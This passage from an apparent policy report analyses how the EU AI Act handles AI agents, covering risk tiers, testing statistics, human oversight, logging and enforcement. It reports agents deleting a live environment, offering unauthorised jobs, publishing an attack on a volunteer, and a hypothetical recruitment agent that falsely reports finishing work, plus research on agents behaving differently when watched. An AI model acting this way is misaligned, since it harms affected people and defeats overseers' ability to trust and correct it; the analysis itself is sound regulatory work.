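The last row is the hardest to classify. Suppose the manager only asks the agent to clear an inbox by Monday, and the inbox contains the 400 applications. The agent ranks them, keeps the best 20 and sends the others a polite rejection. The rejected applicants lose their chance of a job, as they would have if the manager had ordered the ranking, but nobody decided to use the agent for hiring. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 does not suit systems whose effective purpose comes from "their own autonomous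 behaviour rather than from a deliberate deployment choice".

### Can a provider write its way out?

In the example, a maker has two reasons to exclude high-risk uses in its paperwork. Without changing the agent, it avoids the high-risk tier and owes no help under Article 25(2) to a customer who ignores the exclusion.

The Commission's draft would make it more expensive for a provider to exclude hiring from its system's permitted uses, because the exclusion would have to be consistent and the provider could no longer advertise to recruiters. Some providers will choose to comply with the high-risk requirements to keep those customers. An authority that suspects evasion can examine a system, order its provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements. These measures constrain providers, but the authority has to find the system before it can act.

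But even an honest exclusion is only a written statement. The draft passage on general-purpose systems requires a provider to describe the limits of use clearly, but not to build an agent that refuses to rank applicants. Lawmakers were stricter in the new ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images, under which a prohibition in the terms of service is no substitute for technical safeguards. They could have treated general-purpose agents the same way and asked what the agent will do when a customer ignores the terms.

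Providers already inside the tier can also benefit from a narrow purpose. In Schnurr's example, a retailer buys software that the vendor has assessed only for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate its own staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. This is probably a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the purpose. If so, the retailer becomes the provider. Schnurr points out that vendors can therefore choose to leave more of the later work to their customers by covering less in the first assessment.

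Better drafting could close much of this gap. The Commission could require technical limits, and lawmakers could make the original provider help every customer who becomes a provider. Neither change would address harm that an agent causes while doing the job its maker sold it to do.

### Harm within a harmless purpose

A risk tier is based on what a system is for. That makes it a good guide to harm that comes from the use itself, as when software ranks an applicant unfairly, but a poor guide to harm that comes from what an agent does while pursuing an ordinary goal.

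In 2025, Anthropic and the AI evaluation company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. They gave the agent the ordinary goal of making a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, talked to customers and could ask people to restock the shelves.

It lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Around 1 April it said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it contacted Anthropic's security staff.

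The model was early by the standards of 2026. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the business much better but still did things nobody had planned. When an employee reported shoplifting, the agent offered that employee a job as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. The agent also had no authority to hire anyone.

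The damage was trivial, and the customers knew they were taking part in an experiment. But the job offer is awkward for a law based on intended purpose. EU law treats recruitment as high-risk. An agent sold to run a snack shop would be outside the high-risk tier, and would stay outside it even if it started offering people jobs.

A case at Amazon had more serious consequences. In December 2025, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending went down in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours. Its sources said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change the system, and the agent had decided it was best to delete the environment and recreate it.

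Amazon disputed this account of the cause and blamed "user error". It said misconfigured access controls had given an engineer's role broader permissions than intended, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the event affected a single service and that no customers had enquired about it. Afterwards it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

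Amazon is right that an agent without permission to delete the environment could not have deleted it. But permission does not explain why deletion seemed the best way to make the change, and an engineer with the same access might well have chosen something less drastic. The agent's access and its choice to delete can both be part of the explanation.

EU law would not have governed an outage in China, but Kiro would be easy to classify in Europe. Its purpose is to write and change software, which Annex III does not list as a use. Annex III does list AI intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, but a general coding tool is not intended as one. A provider could give the same agent access to a test folder or to a hospital's live database, and its tier under Annex III would not change as long as its stated purpose remained software development.

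The second part of the definition of a safety component concerns the consequences of failure, but it matters only for regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. There is no equivalent for a stand-alone agent.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III and has to review the list every year. But under Article 7 it can add only uses that fall within the eight areas already listed, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Those areas don't include general software development or shopkeeping.

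## Can a provider assess risks that it cannot foresee?

Suppose the hotel group replaces its office agent with one built for recruitment, whose provider accepts that it is high-risk. The personnel manager gives the agent 400 applications for a receptionist's job and until Friday to choose 20 people to interview. The agent assesses 340 applications, runs short of time, rejects the other 60 unread, and reports that it has assessed all 400. The example is invented, but agents took similar shortcuts in many of the 2026 tests.

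This time, nobody disputes that the agent belongs in the high-risk tier. The question is whether that tier's duties would lead the provider to discover this behaviour before it sells the agent.

### What the provider must do before sale

The provider's main duty is risk management, which the European Commission's *Article 9* sets out as a process that continues for as long as the system exists. The provider must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose. It must estimate the seriousness of these risks and of any that may emerge from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must then design the system to remove or reduce them as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and inform its customers. The remaining (residual) risk must be "acceptable".

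The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites the same definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product safety standards. It also describes an older definition by Kaplan and Garrick, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The older definition makes the difficulty with agents easier to see, because someone has to think of a scenario before anyone can estimate its likelihood or consequences.

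The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk, and Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that it lacks numeric thresholds for harms such as bias and intrusion into privacy. Teichmann reads the Act to mean that a provider should not release a system if its risk remains unacceptable even after state-of-the-art measures. The provider is the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

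Before sale, the provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. The maker of the recruitment agent might allow it to reject applications without reading them in at most one recruitment in 1,000, and then test whether it stays within that limit. Setting the threshold before the test prevents the provider from choosing one to fit the results.

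Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it therefore deals poorly with harm from emergent behaviour that providers did not anticipate. For the recruitment agent, this limit seems less of an obstacle than the restriction to "foreseeable" risks. Once the provider has thought of the risk that the agent will reject applications without reading them, it can build software that blocks a rejection until the agent has opened the application.

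### Accuracy and robustness

The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use.

The recruitment agent could have a high accuracy figure even though it did not read 60 of the 400 applications. Suppose it perfectly ranks the applications it reads, and the order in which applications arrive is unrelated to their quality. On average, three of the best 20 applicants will be among the 60 it did not read, and three weaker applicants will take their places. That makes six wrong decisions out of 400, or an accuracy of 98.5%. The provider could print this figure in the instructions.

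Some tasks have no correct answer to measure against. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness a better fit for agents, because it concerns how stable a system's behaviour is when conditions change. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This could oblige providers to prepare for problems that arise between agents. As an example, they mention pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to increase margins at customers' expense.

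But the remedies Article 15 names are backup systems and fail-safe plans, which suit a component that breaks. The recruitment agent did not break, and a backup copy would probably have taken the same shortcut. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the article largely does not cover systems that pursue goals in unintended ways. Protection against such behaviour therefore depends mostly on Article 9.

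### Is an agent's own conduct "misuse"?

Article 9 treats intended use and misuse differently, so it matters which one the unread applications fall under. Misuse must be "not in accordance with" the system's intended purpose, and may result from foreseeable human behaviour or "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". The definition in the Commission's original proposal, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I*, did not mention other AI systems. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists reasonably foreseeable misuse among core concepts that the Act leaves undefined or defines in a way that raises as many questions as it answers.

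On a close reading, the definition does not cover what the recruitment agent did. Misuse is a kind of use, and the hotel used the agent to select applicants, as the provider intended. The reference to other systems broadens the definition somewhat. If another company's scheduling agent gives the recruitment agent a task outside its purpose, that may be misuse even though no person did anything unusual. But this still concerns what others do with the agent, not a shortcut that the agent takes while doing its proper job.

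The shortcut fits better under Article 9(2)(a), the duty to identify risks that the system "can pose" when customers use it as intended. This wording does not limit what can cause the risk. Leaving sixty applications unread is a risk to fundamental rights whether it results from a programming error, bad data or something the agent learned in training.

A provider that managed to label its agent's shortcuts as misuse could argue that it had no duty to train them away. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that providers should not have to give a system specific additional training to address foreseeable misuse, although it encourages them to consider it. The provider could also point to Article 9(2)(d), which requires measures against the risks identified under 9(2)(a).

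An agent that strays from its purpose is a harder case. If the recruitment agent opens the hotel's payroll records to compare applicants with current staff, the hotel is still using it for recruitment, so Article 9(2)(a) still seems to apply. But the provider could argue that nobody intended the agent to read payroll records, so this was not use "in accordance with its intended purpose". Applying the article here would protect people better, but the text does not settle whether it applies.

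Even the broader duty covers only known and reasonably foreseeable risks. After the tests of 2026, those include skipped work and false reports, but a provider might be able to disregard a failure that researchers have described only recently. Under a draft European standard, partly reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, providers take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". According to a note in the draft, this does not necessarily include research that is still experimental.

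### Faroldi's argument

Some scholars think better wording would not solve the problem. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that regulation assumes people can predict and control the risks of an activity. With an agent, the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means. Reed and colleagues also find that knowledge is scattered along the supply chain. A company that builds a recruitment agent on another firm's model may not learn of the model's weaknesses, because the other firm keeps them confidential or does not know about them. Reed and colleagues conclude that holding people responsible on the basis of foresight and control "may become increasingly unworkable".

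Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, goes further. Faroldi directs a research centre at the University of Pavia and served on a working group for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models. The argument starts from what the risk assessment of a product needs:

- a stable intended purpose that limits what the product may do;
- a bounded set of foreseeable misuses;
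- probabilities and severities of harm that the assessor can know and combine.

According to Faroldi, general agents supply none of these, so this kind of risk assessment cannot work for them. Better data and more careful testing would not help, because the failure follows from what it means to be a general agent.

Faroldi argues that a general agent is valuable because it does whatever the user needs, so a purpose such as "helping users" is too broad to reveal any particular risk, and a narrower one would misdescribe the product. The argument is convincing for the general assistants that the Commission's draft guidelines would treat as high-risk by default. Their providers would have to assess hiring, exam scoring and every other listed use they had not excluded.

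The recruitment agent has a clear purpose, so the premise is false for agents like it. But a clear purpose helped less than Faroldi's account of ordinary products would suggest. The provider knew from it what result the customer wanted, but not how the agent would reach that result. To find out what could go wrong, the provider would do better to list the agent's tools and the systems it can access.

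Faroldi contrasts a coffee machine, which people can misuse in a few ways, with a coding agent, which can combine actions in sequences that no developer anticipated. The agent finds some of these sequences itself, and those would not be misuse under the Act, but nobody could list all the risks of intended use either.

Car manufacturers test brakes without listing every possible crash. The maker of the recruitment agent could similarly list kinds of failure, such as skipped work, false reports, leaks of personal data and messages sent without authority, and test for each. Article 9 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks, but it does not require a complete catalogue of actions.

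This reply is limited because a provider can learn little about severity from a broad category. "Cheating to finish a task" covers both an unread job application and the break-in at Hugging Face, and a provider that had only the first in mind would badly underestimate the second. Some kinds of behaviour are also surprising. For example, OpenAI had little reason to test whether its models talked too much about goblins.

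Faroldi points out that an agent's actions, such as sending an email, altering a file or starting a payment, change the situation in which harm may occur, and so can change the probabilities that the assessor is trying to estimate. Estimation is still possible. Drivers also change their own risk by speeding up or slowing down, and insurers still estimate how often they crash. If testers let an agent complete whole tasks and count the harmful outcomes, the count includes the effects of the agent's actions. The estimate becomes unreliable when customers use the agent in conditions that differ from the tests.

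Faroldi accepts that risk is measurable in sufficiently closed settings, such as a coding agent confined to an isolated test environment or a medical assistant that follows a fixed protocol. Risk is then a property of the agent and its environment together. Faroldi suggests that an assessor could measure it either by estimating the expected gap between what the agent does and what an ideal agent would do, or by writing down constraints, such as "do not deceive", and adding up the probabilities of violating them. An agent that breaks one constraint in 1% of tasks and another in 0.2% would score 0.012. A regulator would still need to weight the constraints, since a misleading email and a deleted database are not equally serious.

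The recruitment agent could fit this approach quite well. The rule "Never reject an application unread" is easy to state, and the provider can check compliance against a log of the files the agent opened. For general agents, Faroldi looks instead to legal norms addressed to the AI itself. But Faroldi also recommends an independent study of whether providers can meaningfully apply Article 9 to agents now on the market, and where product-style assessment remains valid. This recommendation suggests that the failure may not be purely conceptual.

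Providers can also make a setting more closed by limiting what an agent can do. If a recruitment agent cannot send rejections, it cannot reject an unread application, whatever it learned in training. This works even if the provider cannot estimate how often the agent would misbehave or explain why. Article 9 allows for such limits by requiring control measures, where appropriate, for risks that the provider cannot eliminate.

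Such limits make the agent less useful. Someone at the hotel would have to send 380 rejections, and might do so without checking whether the agent had read the applications. Limits are also harder to enforce on an agent that can browse the web and write its own programs than on one that can only fill in a form. Faroldi's argument is therefore strongest for agents that customers buy because they have few such limits.

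### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose the provider foresaw that the agent might reject applications unread, and tested for this in 3,000 independent simulated recruitments. Even if the agent never did so in the tests, the true rate of such rejections could still be above zero.

If the probability of a violation in each run is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. With 3,000 runs:

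(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

An agent with a true violation rate of 0.1% would have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If customers ran a million recruitments with such an agent, they could expect violations in about 1,000 of them. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

The upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean runs, provided there are more than a few dozen. The table gives rounded figures from the exact formula.

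| Clean test runs | Upper limit on the true rate (95% confidence) | Violations in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 450,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The top row is relevant to Gray Swan's tracker, which ran each variant of a task five times. Five clean runs would be very weak evidence about that variant, although an average over many scenarios is stronger evidence about the agent as a whole.

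Whether 0.1% is acceptable depends on how serious the harm would be. A thousand clumsily worded emails would hardly matter, but a thousand recruitments in which people lost their chance of a job would. For an agent that could delete a hospital's records, even the bottom row of the table might not be reassuring. The worse the possible harm, the more clean runs a provider needs before it can rely on testing alone.

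The runs must also be independent. If the provider writes 30 job advertisements and runs the system 100 times on each, it will have 3,000 results from only 30 situations. It will learn much more about those 30 advertisements than about the next customer's.

### When tests differ from real use

Even with independent runs, the upper limit holds only for the situations from which the provider drew its tests. For example, all 3,000 simulated recruitments might have given the agent plenty of time, while 2% of recruitments in real use have a deadline that is too tight. If the agent rejects some applications unread in half of those, the overall violation rate is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%. That is 10,000 violations in a million uses, ten times the upper limit. The provider could run three million more tests without tight deadlines and still not discover the problem.

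This happened with the CoinRun agent, which would have passed any number of tests in which the coin was on the right. Gardhouse and colleagues give a more recent example from Project Vend. The improved shopkeeping agent had done well in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Providers can make their tests more like real use. Article 9 permits testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing for the intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A trial with a few hotels might well have revealed what happens when the deadline is too tight. It would have revealed less about how the agent behaves when later customers connect it to tools that the hotels did not have.

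Tests can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring but behave differently otherwise. The tests then don't measure what customers need to know, which is how often the agent misbehaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

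Realistic tests may help, but the provider may not know which details reveal that they are tests. Even the lack of spelling mistakes in 400 CVs could be enough. A test could also overstate or understate the problem, since a model might behave more carelessly if it treated the situation as an exercise. A provider can treat its test result as an upper limit for real use only if it has separate evidence that the model behaves the same way in both. Records of real use could supply that evidence, but most of them will not exist until after the sale.

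### Where the technical standards stand

Article 9 does not specify how many tests are enough, so providers will look to the harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

The only harmonised standard so far, EN 18286 on quality management, is of limited help here because it concerns how a company organises its work. A company could have excellent procedures and still not know what its agent does when time runs out. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links the standard to Article 17 of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it became applicable on 14 October 2026.

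The standard that matters most for Article 9 is still a draft, prEN 18228. The standards bodies put it out for consultation in May 2026 and, according to iTeh Standards, plan to publish it on 30 March 2027, about eight months before the duties for Annex III systems start. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the date the consultation closed in Germany. A separate standard on accuracy is further behind; DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists it as a project that began only in August 2026.

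The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two providers of recruitment agents could therefore follow the same standard while one accepts unread applications in perhaps one recruitment in 100 and the other in one in 10,000. Some freedom is sensible in a standard that has to cover both exam scoring and border control, but it lets the company that wants to sell the product set the most important limit.

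The draft's table of contents has no heading for agents and shows no separate method for them of the kind Faroldi recommends. Its terms for AI systems include continuous learning but not agents. An agent's conduct could still come under the general headings on a system's risk-related characteristics and on hazards and risk scenarios.

It may be too late to add one to the first edition. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced an exceptional procedure (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A draft that gets a positive result in consultation can skip the final vote, in which case comments from the consultation go into the next version. If the bodies use this procedure for the risk management standard, they could agree that it neglects agents and still publish it unchanged.

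Outsiders also have trouble following these decisions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent.

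## Can oversight and monitoring catch what the assessment missed?

The provider of the recruitment agent may never have tested what it does when time runs out. Once a hotel starts using the agent, the AI Act requires someone at the hotel to oversee it, the agent to keep logs, and the provider to continue monitoring it. The authorities can also step in if the agent turns out to be dangerous.

These safeguards can work even if nobody predicted the failure. But someone has to notice it soon enough to prevent or repair the damage.

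### What the supervisor must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The supervisor must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret the system's output, override or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or something similar. This oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements.

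Article 14 mostly leaves open when the supervisor has to act. For some biometric identification, two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone relies on it. For other systems, the oversight measures need only be "appropriate and proportionate". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean that a person must approve an action in advance only if the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. A hotel might therefore be allowed to check its agent's rejections after the agent has sent them.

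Under the Act, the provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the customer to set up. The customer must assign competent people, follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if a risk arises. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that this division of duties does not require customers to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. This may go too far. If the instructions tell the hotel to approve every rejection, letting the agent send them unchecked arguably breaches those instructions. But a provider that sells the agent as a way to save labour has little reason to write such an instruction.

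### Would anyone notice?

In the example, the personnel manager receives 20 sensible candidates and a report that the agent assessed all 400 applications, so nothing looks wrong. To discover that the agent rejected 60 applications without reading them, the manager would have to compare the report with a log of the files the agent opened. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and others in which agents reported finishing tasks although the state of the system contradicted their reports, so the agent's own account is a poor basis for oversight.

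People also tend to rely too much on a machine's output, which is called automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to help supervisors remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for dividing responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Awareness may not be enough, since a manager who knows about the bias can still approve the two-hundredth plausible rejection without reading it. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who formally make the final decision will eventually "rubber-stamp" the AI's suggestions.

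A diligent manager could still catch this particular failure with a spot check. The agent rejected 380 people, 320 after reading their applications and 60 without. If the manager picks 20 rejections at random and looks each one up in the log, the probability that the agent had read all 20 is:

(320/380) × (319/379) × … × (301/361) ≈ 0.03

The manager therefore has about a 97% chance of finding at least one unread application. If the agent had skipped only one, the chance would be 20/380, or about 5%. Spot checks work for failures that are common and leave a trace. To be sure of finding a single unread application, the manager would have to check all 380 rejections. Reviewing them properly, at two minutes each, would take nearly 13 hours, much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that close oversight can undermine the main reason for buying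 an agent, its ability to work alone.

The manager also needs the right skills. Someone good at choosing receptionists may not know how an agent plans its work. Under the 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council, companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any particular level. Even an expert may know too little about the underlying model. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the model developer's disclosure duties too general to support close oversight of an agent.

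### When stopping comes too late

A stop button works well if the harm is visible and builds up slowly. But an agent could send all 380 rejections before the manager finishes reading the first few. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, Article 14 assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and that it is technically possible to halt or reverse its actions.

They also doubt that emergency kill switches will work, because someone has to specify in advance which events trigger them. This objection applies mainly to automatic switches, because a manager who notices something odd can press a stop button without having predicted the problem.

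It is less clear what stopping would achieve. Under Article 14, the system should halt in a "safe state". A lift can do this by stopping at the next floor, but an agent that has wrongly rejected half the applicants has no equivalent. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that agents may place orders or make payments that nobody can undo. They also describe a case from February 2026, in which an agent using software called OpenClaw published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Someone could take such an article down, but people would already have read it.

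Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough when an action can't be undone and that leaves an unacceptable risk. Their examples include emailing outsiders, making payments and changing a live database. They recommend asking a person to confirm such actions first, adding undo functions where possible, and letting customers adjust how much the agent may do alone. To keep the agent useful, its software could pause only the steps that depend on the pending decision. The recruitment agent could then arrange the interviews while the manager checks the rejections.

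Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority's guidance of February 2026 adopts a "rule of 2", under which an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people unless a human oversees it. The recruitment agent combines all three, since it opens files from strangers, handles personal information and rejects applicants. The rule is useful because a company can apply it by checking what the agent has access to, without predicting what the agent will do.

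Nannini and colleagues want the controls placed outside the model, where the agent cannot change them. They note that a model's training material contains many examples of people and organisations evading oversight, and that reinforcement learning may reward evasion by accident. Telling the agent to respect its supervisor is therefore not a substitute for external controls.

### Logs and agents that change

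Article 12 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Logs can be useful even if a supervisor doesn't react in time, and could show the 60 unopened applications months later. But they help only if they record the right events and someone examines them. A log of the emails the agent sent would not show which applications it had failed to open.

Nannini and colleagues argue that, under the duties on logging, oversight and monitoring, providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" on the EU market.

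The argument starts from the provider's assessment before sale, which covers only the behaviour the provider foresaw. An agent is allowed to choose between documented tools, or use what it learns during a session, if the provider tested and documented this. But it could also combine tools in new ways, build up memories that change how it works, or find ways around its supervisor. If such a change affects compliance, it may be a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment. The provider therefore has to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation between runs. Otherwise, it cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements for oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring.

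Suppose the recruitment agent leaves applications unread in 1% of recruitments in January and 4% in June. The increase could be due to chance, busier hotels in June, or a change in the agent's behaviour caused by its stored memories. The provider can test these explanations only if it saved the agent's memory, tools and rules in January, so that it can run the old version on June's tasks and compare the results.

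The argument is sound, but it applies only to agents whose drift the provider cannot trace. Nannini and colleagues propose a remedy: regular snapshots of the agent's state, continuous comparison with its behaviour at the original assessment, and a new assessment when the difference exceeds a set threshold. They also cite work by Rath showing that drift can be measured in multi-agent systems, although it is not steady and current monitoring tools are not designed to detect it. A provider with good records might therefore comply. The requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply, although Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that their view was already "the current legal position".

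### Monitoring after sale

Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after sale according to a written plan. The provider can detect failures that a single customer would rarely encounter. Suppose 500 hotels each use the agent for two recruitments a month, and in one recruitment in 1,000 it rejects applicants without reading their applications. An average hotel would encounter this about once every 40 years, but the provider could expect to find a case every month if it examined all 1,000 recruitments.

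Monitoring works only if the provider receives suitable data from its customers and looks for more than complaints. Rejected applicants will rarely complain that nobody read their applications, because they have no way of knowing.

It is not yet clear how much monitoring the Commission will expect. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, an online copy of the Act's older text, gives 2 February 2026 as the deadline for a template for monitoring plans. The 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. According to the amendment's recitals, this will let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. The amendment also gives providers of Annex III systems only three months between the guidance deadline and the start of their duties.

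### What the authorities can do

Critics of the risk tiers often leave out authorities' powers over systems already on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority must evaluate any AI system, whatever its tier, if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The procedure has applied since 2 August 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues list investigative powers that include unannounced inspections and, under certain conditions, access to source code. Article 80 also lets an authority examine a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk.

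The power to order changes is narrower. Under Article 79, the authority checks whether the system complies with the Act and can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it only if it does not comply. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, the authority must also require measures against a system that complies but still presents a risk. This article covers only high-risk systems.

| | The system breaks the Act's rules | The system complies but presents a risk |
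|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | The authority can order changes or withdrawal (Article 79) | The authority must require measures to remove the risk (Article 82) |
| Any other system | The authority can order changes or withdrawal (Article 79) | Neither article provides for an order |

The bottom right-hand cell matters most for a general coding agent or an agent that runs a shop. Such an agent is usually outside the high-risk tier and subject to few requirements, so an authority might find it dangerous but have no basis under these articles to order a change. The authority could perhaps rely on the EU's general market surveillance rules, which apply alongside the Act, but the Act has no procedure for this case.

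Article 79 covers only risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An agent that deletes a hospital's patient records clearly presents such a risk, but one that deletes a company's accounts may cause an expensive loss without doing so.

A national authority cannot act alone on many leading agents. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has had exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The AI Office can also open an investigation without a request.

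### How quickly can they act?

The time limits vary from days to months.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| An authority takes measures after a provider reports a serious incident with a high-risk system | 7 days |
| A company corrects, withdraws or recalls a system that breaks the rules | At most 15 working days |
| Other authorities or the Commission object to a national ban | 3 months, or 30 days for prohibited practices |
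| The AI Office says whether it will act on a national request | 4 months |
| The Parliament or the Council objects to a new high-risk use | 3 months, extendable by 3 |

Enforcement will probably be slower than the table suggests, because Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation. Investigators may need months to work out why an agent behaved as it did. But a national ban can take effect while other authorities are still considering whether to object. If one objects, the Commission reviews the ban under Article 81.

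Software also has an advantage over toys and lifts, because a provider that runs the agent on its own servers can change or switch off every copy at once. Gardhouse and colleagues note that authorities can sometimes ask third parties to restrict access to a system. Both measures would be much harder with an agent that customers run on their own computers.

The Commission's power to add uses to the high-risk list is slower. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, it does not start until 2 December 2027. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* shows that a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already on the list. The Commission would have to gather evidence, draft the change, and then wait three to six months for possible objections. This process could work for a new kind of hiring software that treats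 applicants unfairly year after year.

For problems outside the eight areas, lawmakers have to change the Act itself. They can do this fairly quickly. The Commission proposed the package that became the 2026 amendment on 19 November 2025, and the amendment's ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images took effect just over a year later, on 2 December 2026, though that is still a long wait for people whose images are already circulating.

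### Slow harm and sudden harm

Even slow enforcement can prevent most of a harm that accumulates gradually. Suppose the recruitment agent rejects applications unread in 1% of the 1,000 recruitments that the 500 hotels run each month. That is 10 recruitments a month, or 600 over five years. An authority that stops the practice after six months is too late for 60 of them but prevents the other 540. Reed and colleagues conclude that retrospective supervision becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI, but that is too pessimistic for repeated failures like this one.

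But if one night an agent deletes the records of every hospital that uses it, all the harm happens before the authority starts investigating. Withdrawing the agent could prevent a repeat, but the seven-day and 15-day limits would make no difference to the first incident. Authorities have more time when harm stays local, because other hospitals can take precautions after one has a failure, but they can't do so if a faulty update reaches them all at once.

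Whether harm is reversible often depends on how soon someone discovers it. Until the hotel fills the job, it can apologise to a rejected applicant and offer an interview. After that, it can pay compensation but cannot easily restore the lost chance. A supervisor who checks the log within a day can therefore prevent harm that an authority could only punish six months later.

Companies can also make more harm reversible. The hotel could hold all rejections for 48 hours, and the hospital could keep backups that the agent cannot reach. Article 14 requires that a supervisor be able to reverse a system's output where appropriate. It does not mention either precaution, but it gives providers a legal reason to build in delays and undo functions. Some actions, such as publishing a patient's medical history, cannot be undone, so the company has to block them or require approval beforehand.

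## Do the separate rules for general-purpose models close the gap?

A coding agent that deletes another team's files and a shop agent that offers someone a job can both fall outside the high-risk tier. But agents like these usually run on a general-purpose model, and the AI Act has separate rules, in Articles 51 to 55, for the companies that develop such models. These rules do not depend on an intended purpose. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

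These rules apply regardless of a model's purpose because its developer cannot know every product that other companies will build on it, and because those companies cannot study the model as closely as the developer can. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore describe the developers as having "a particular role and responsibility" in the supply chain.

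Most providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must look for dangerous behaviour.

### Which models have systemic risk?

The Act defines systemic risk as large-scale risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through the products that companies build on the model. The Commission expects the threshold for high-impact capabilities to rise as the most advanced models improve.

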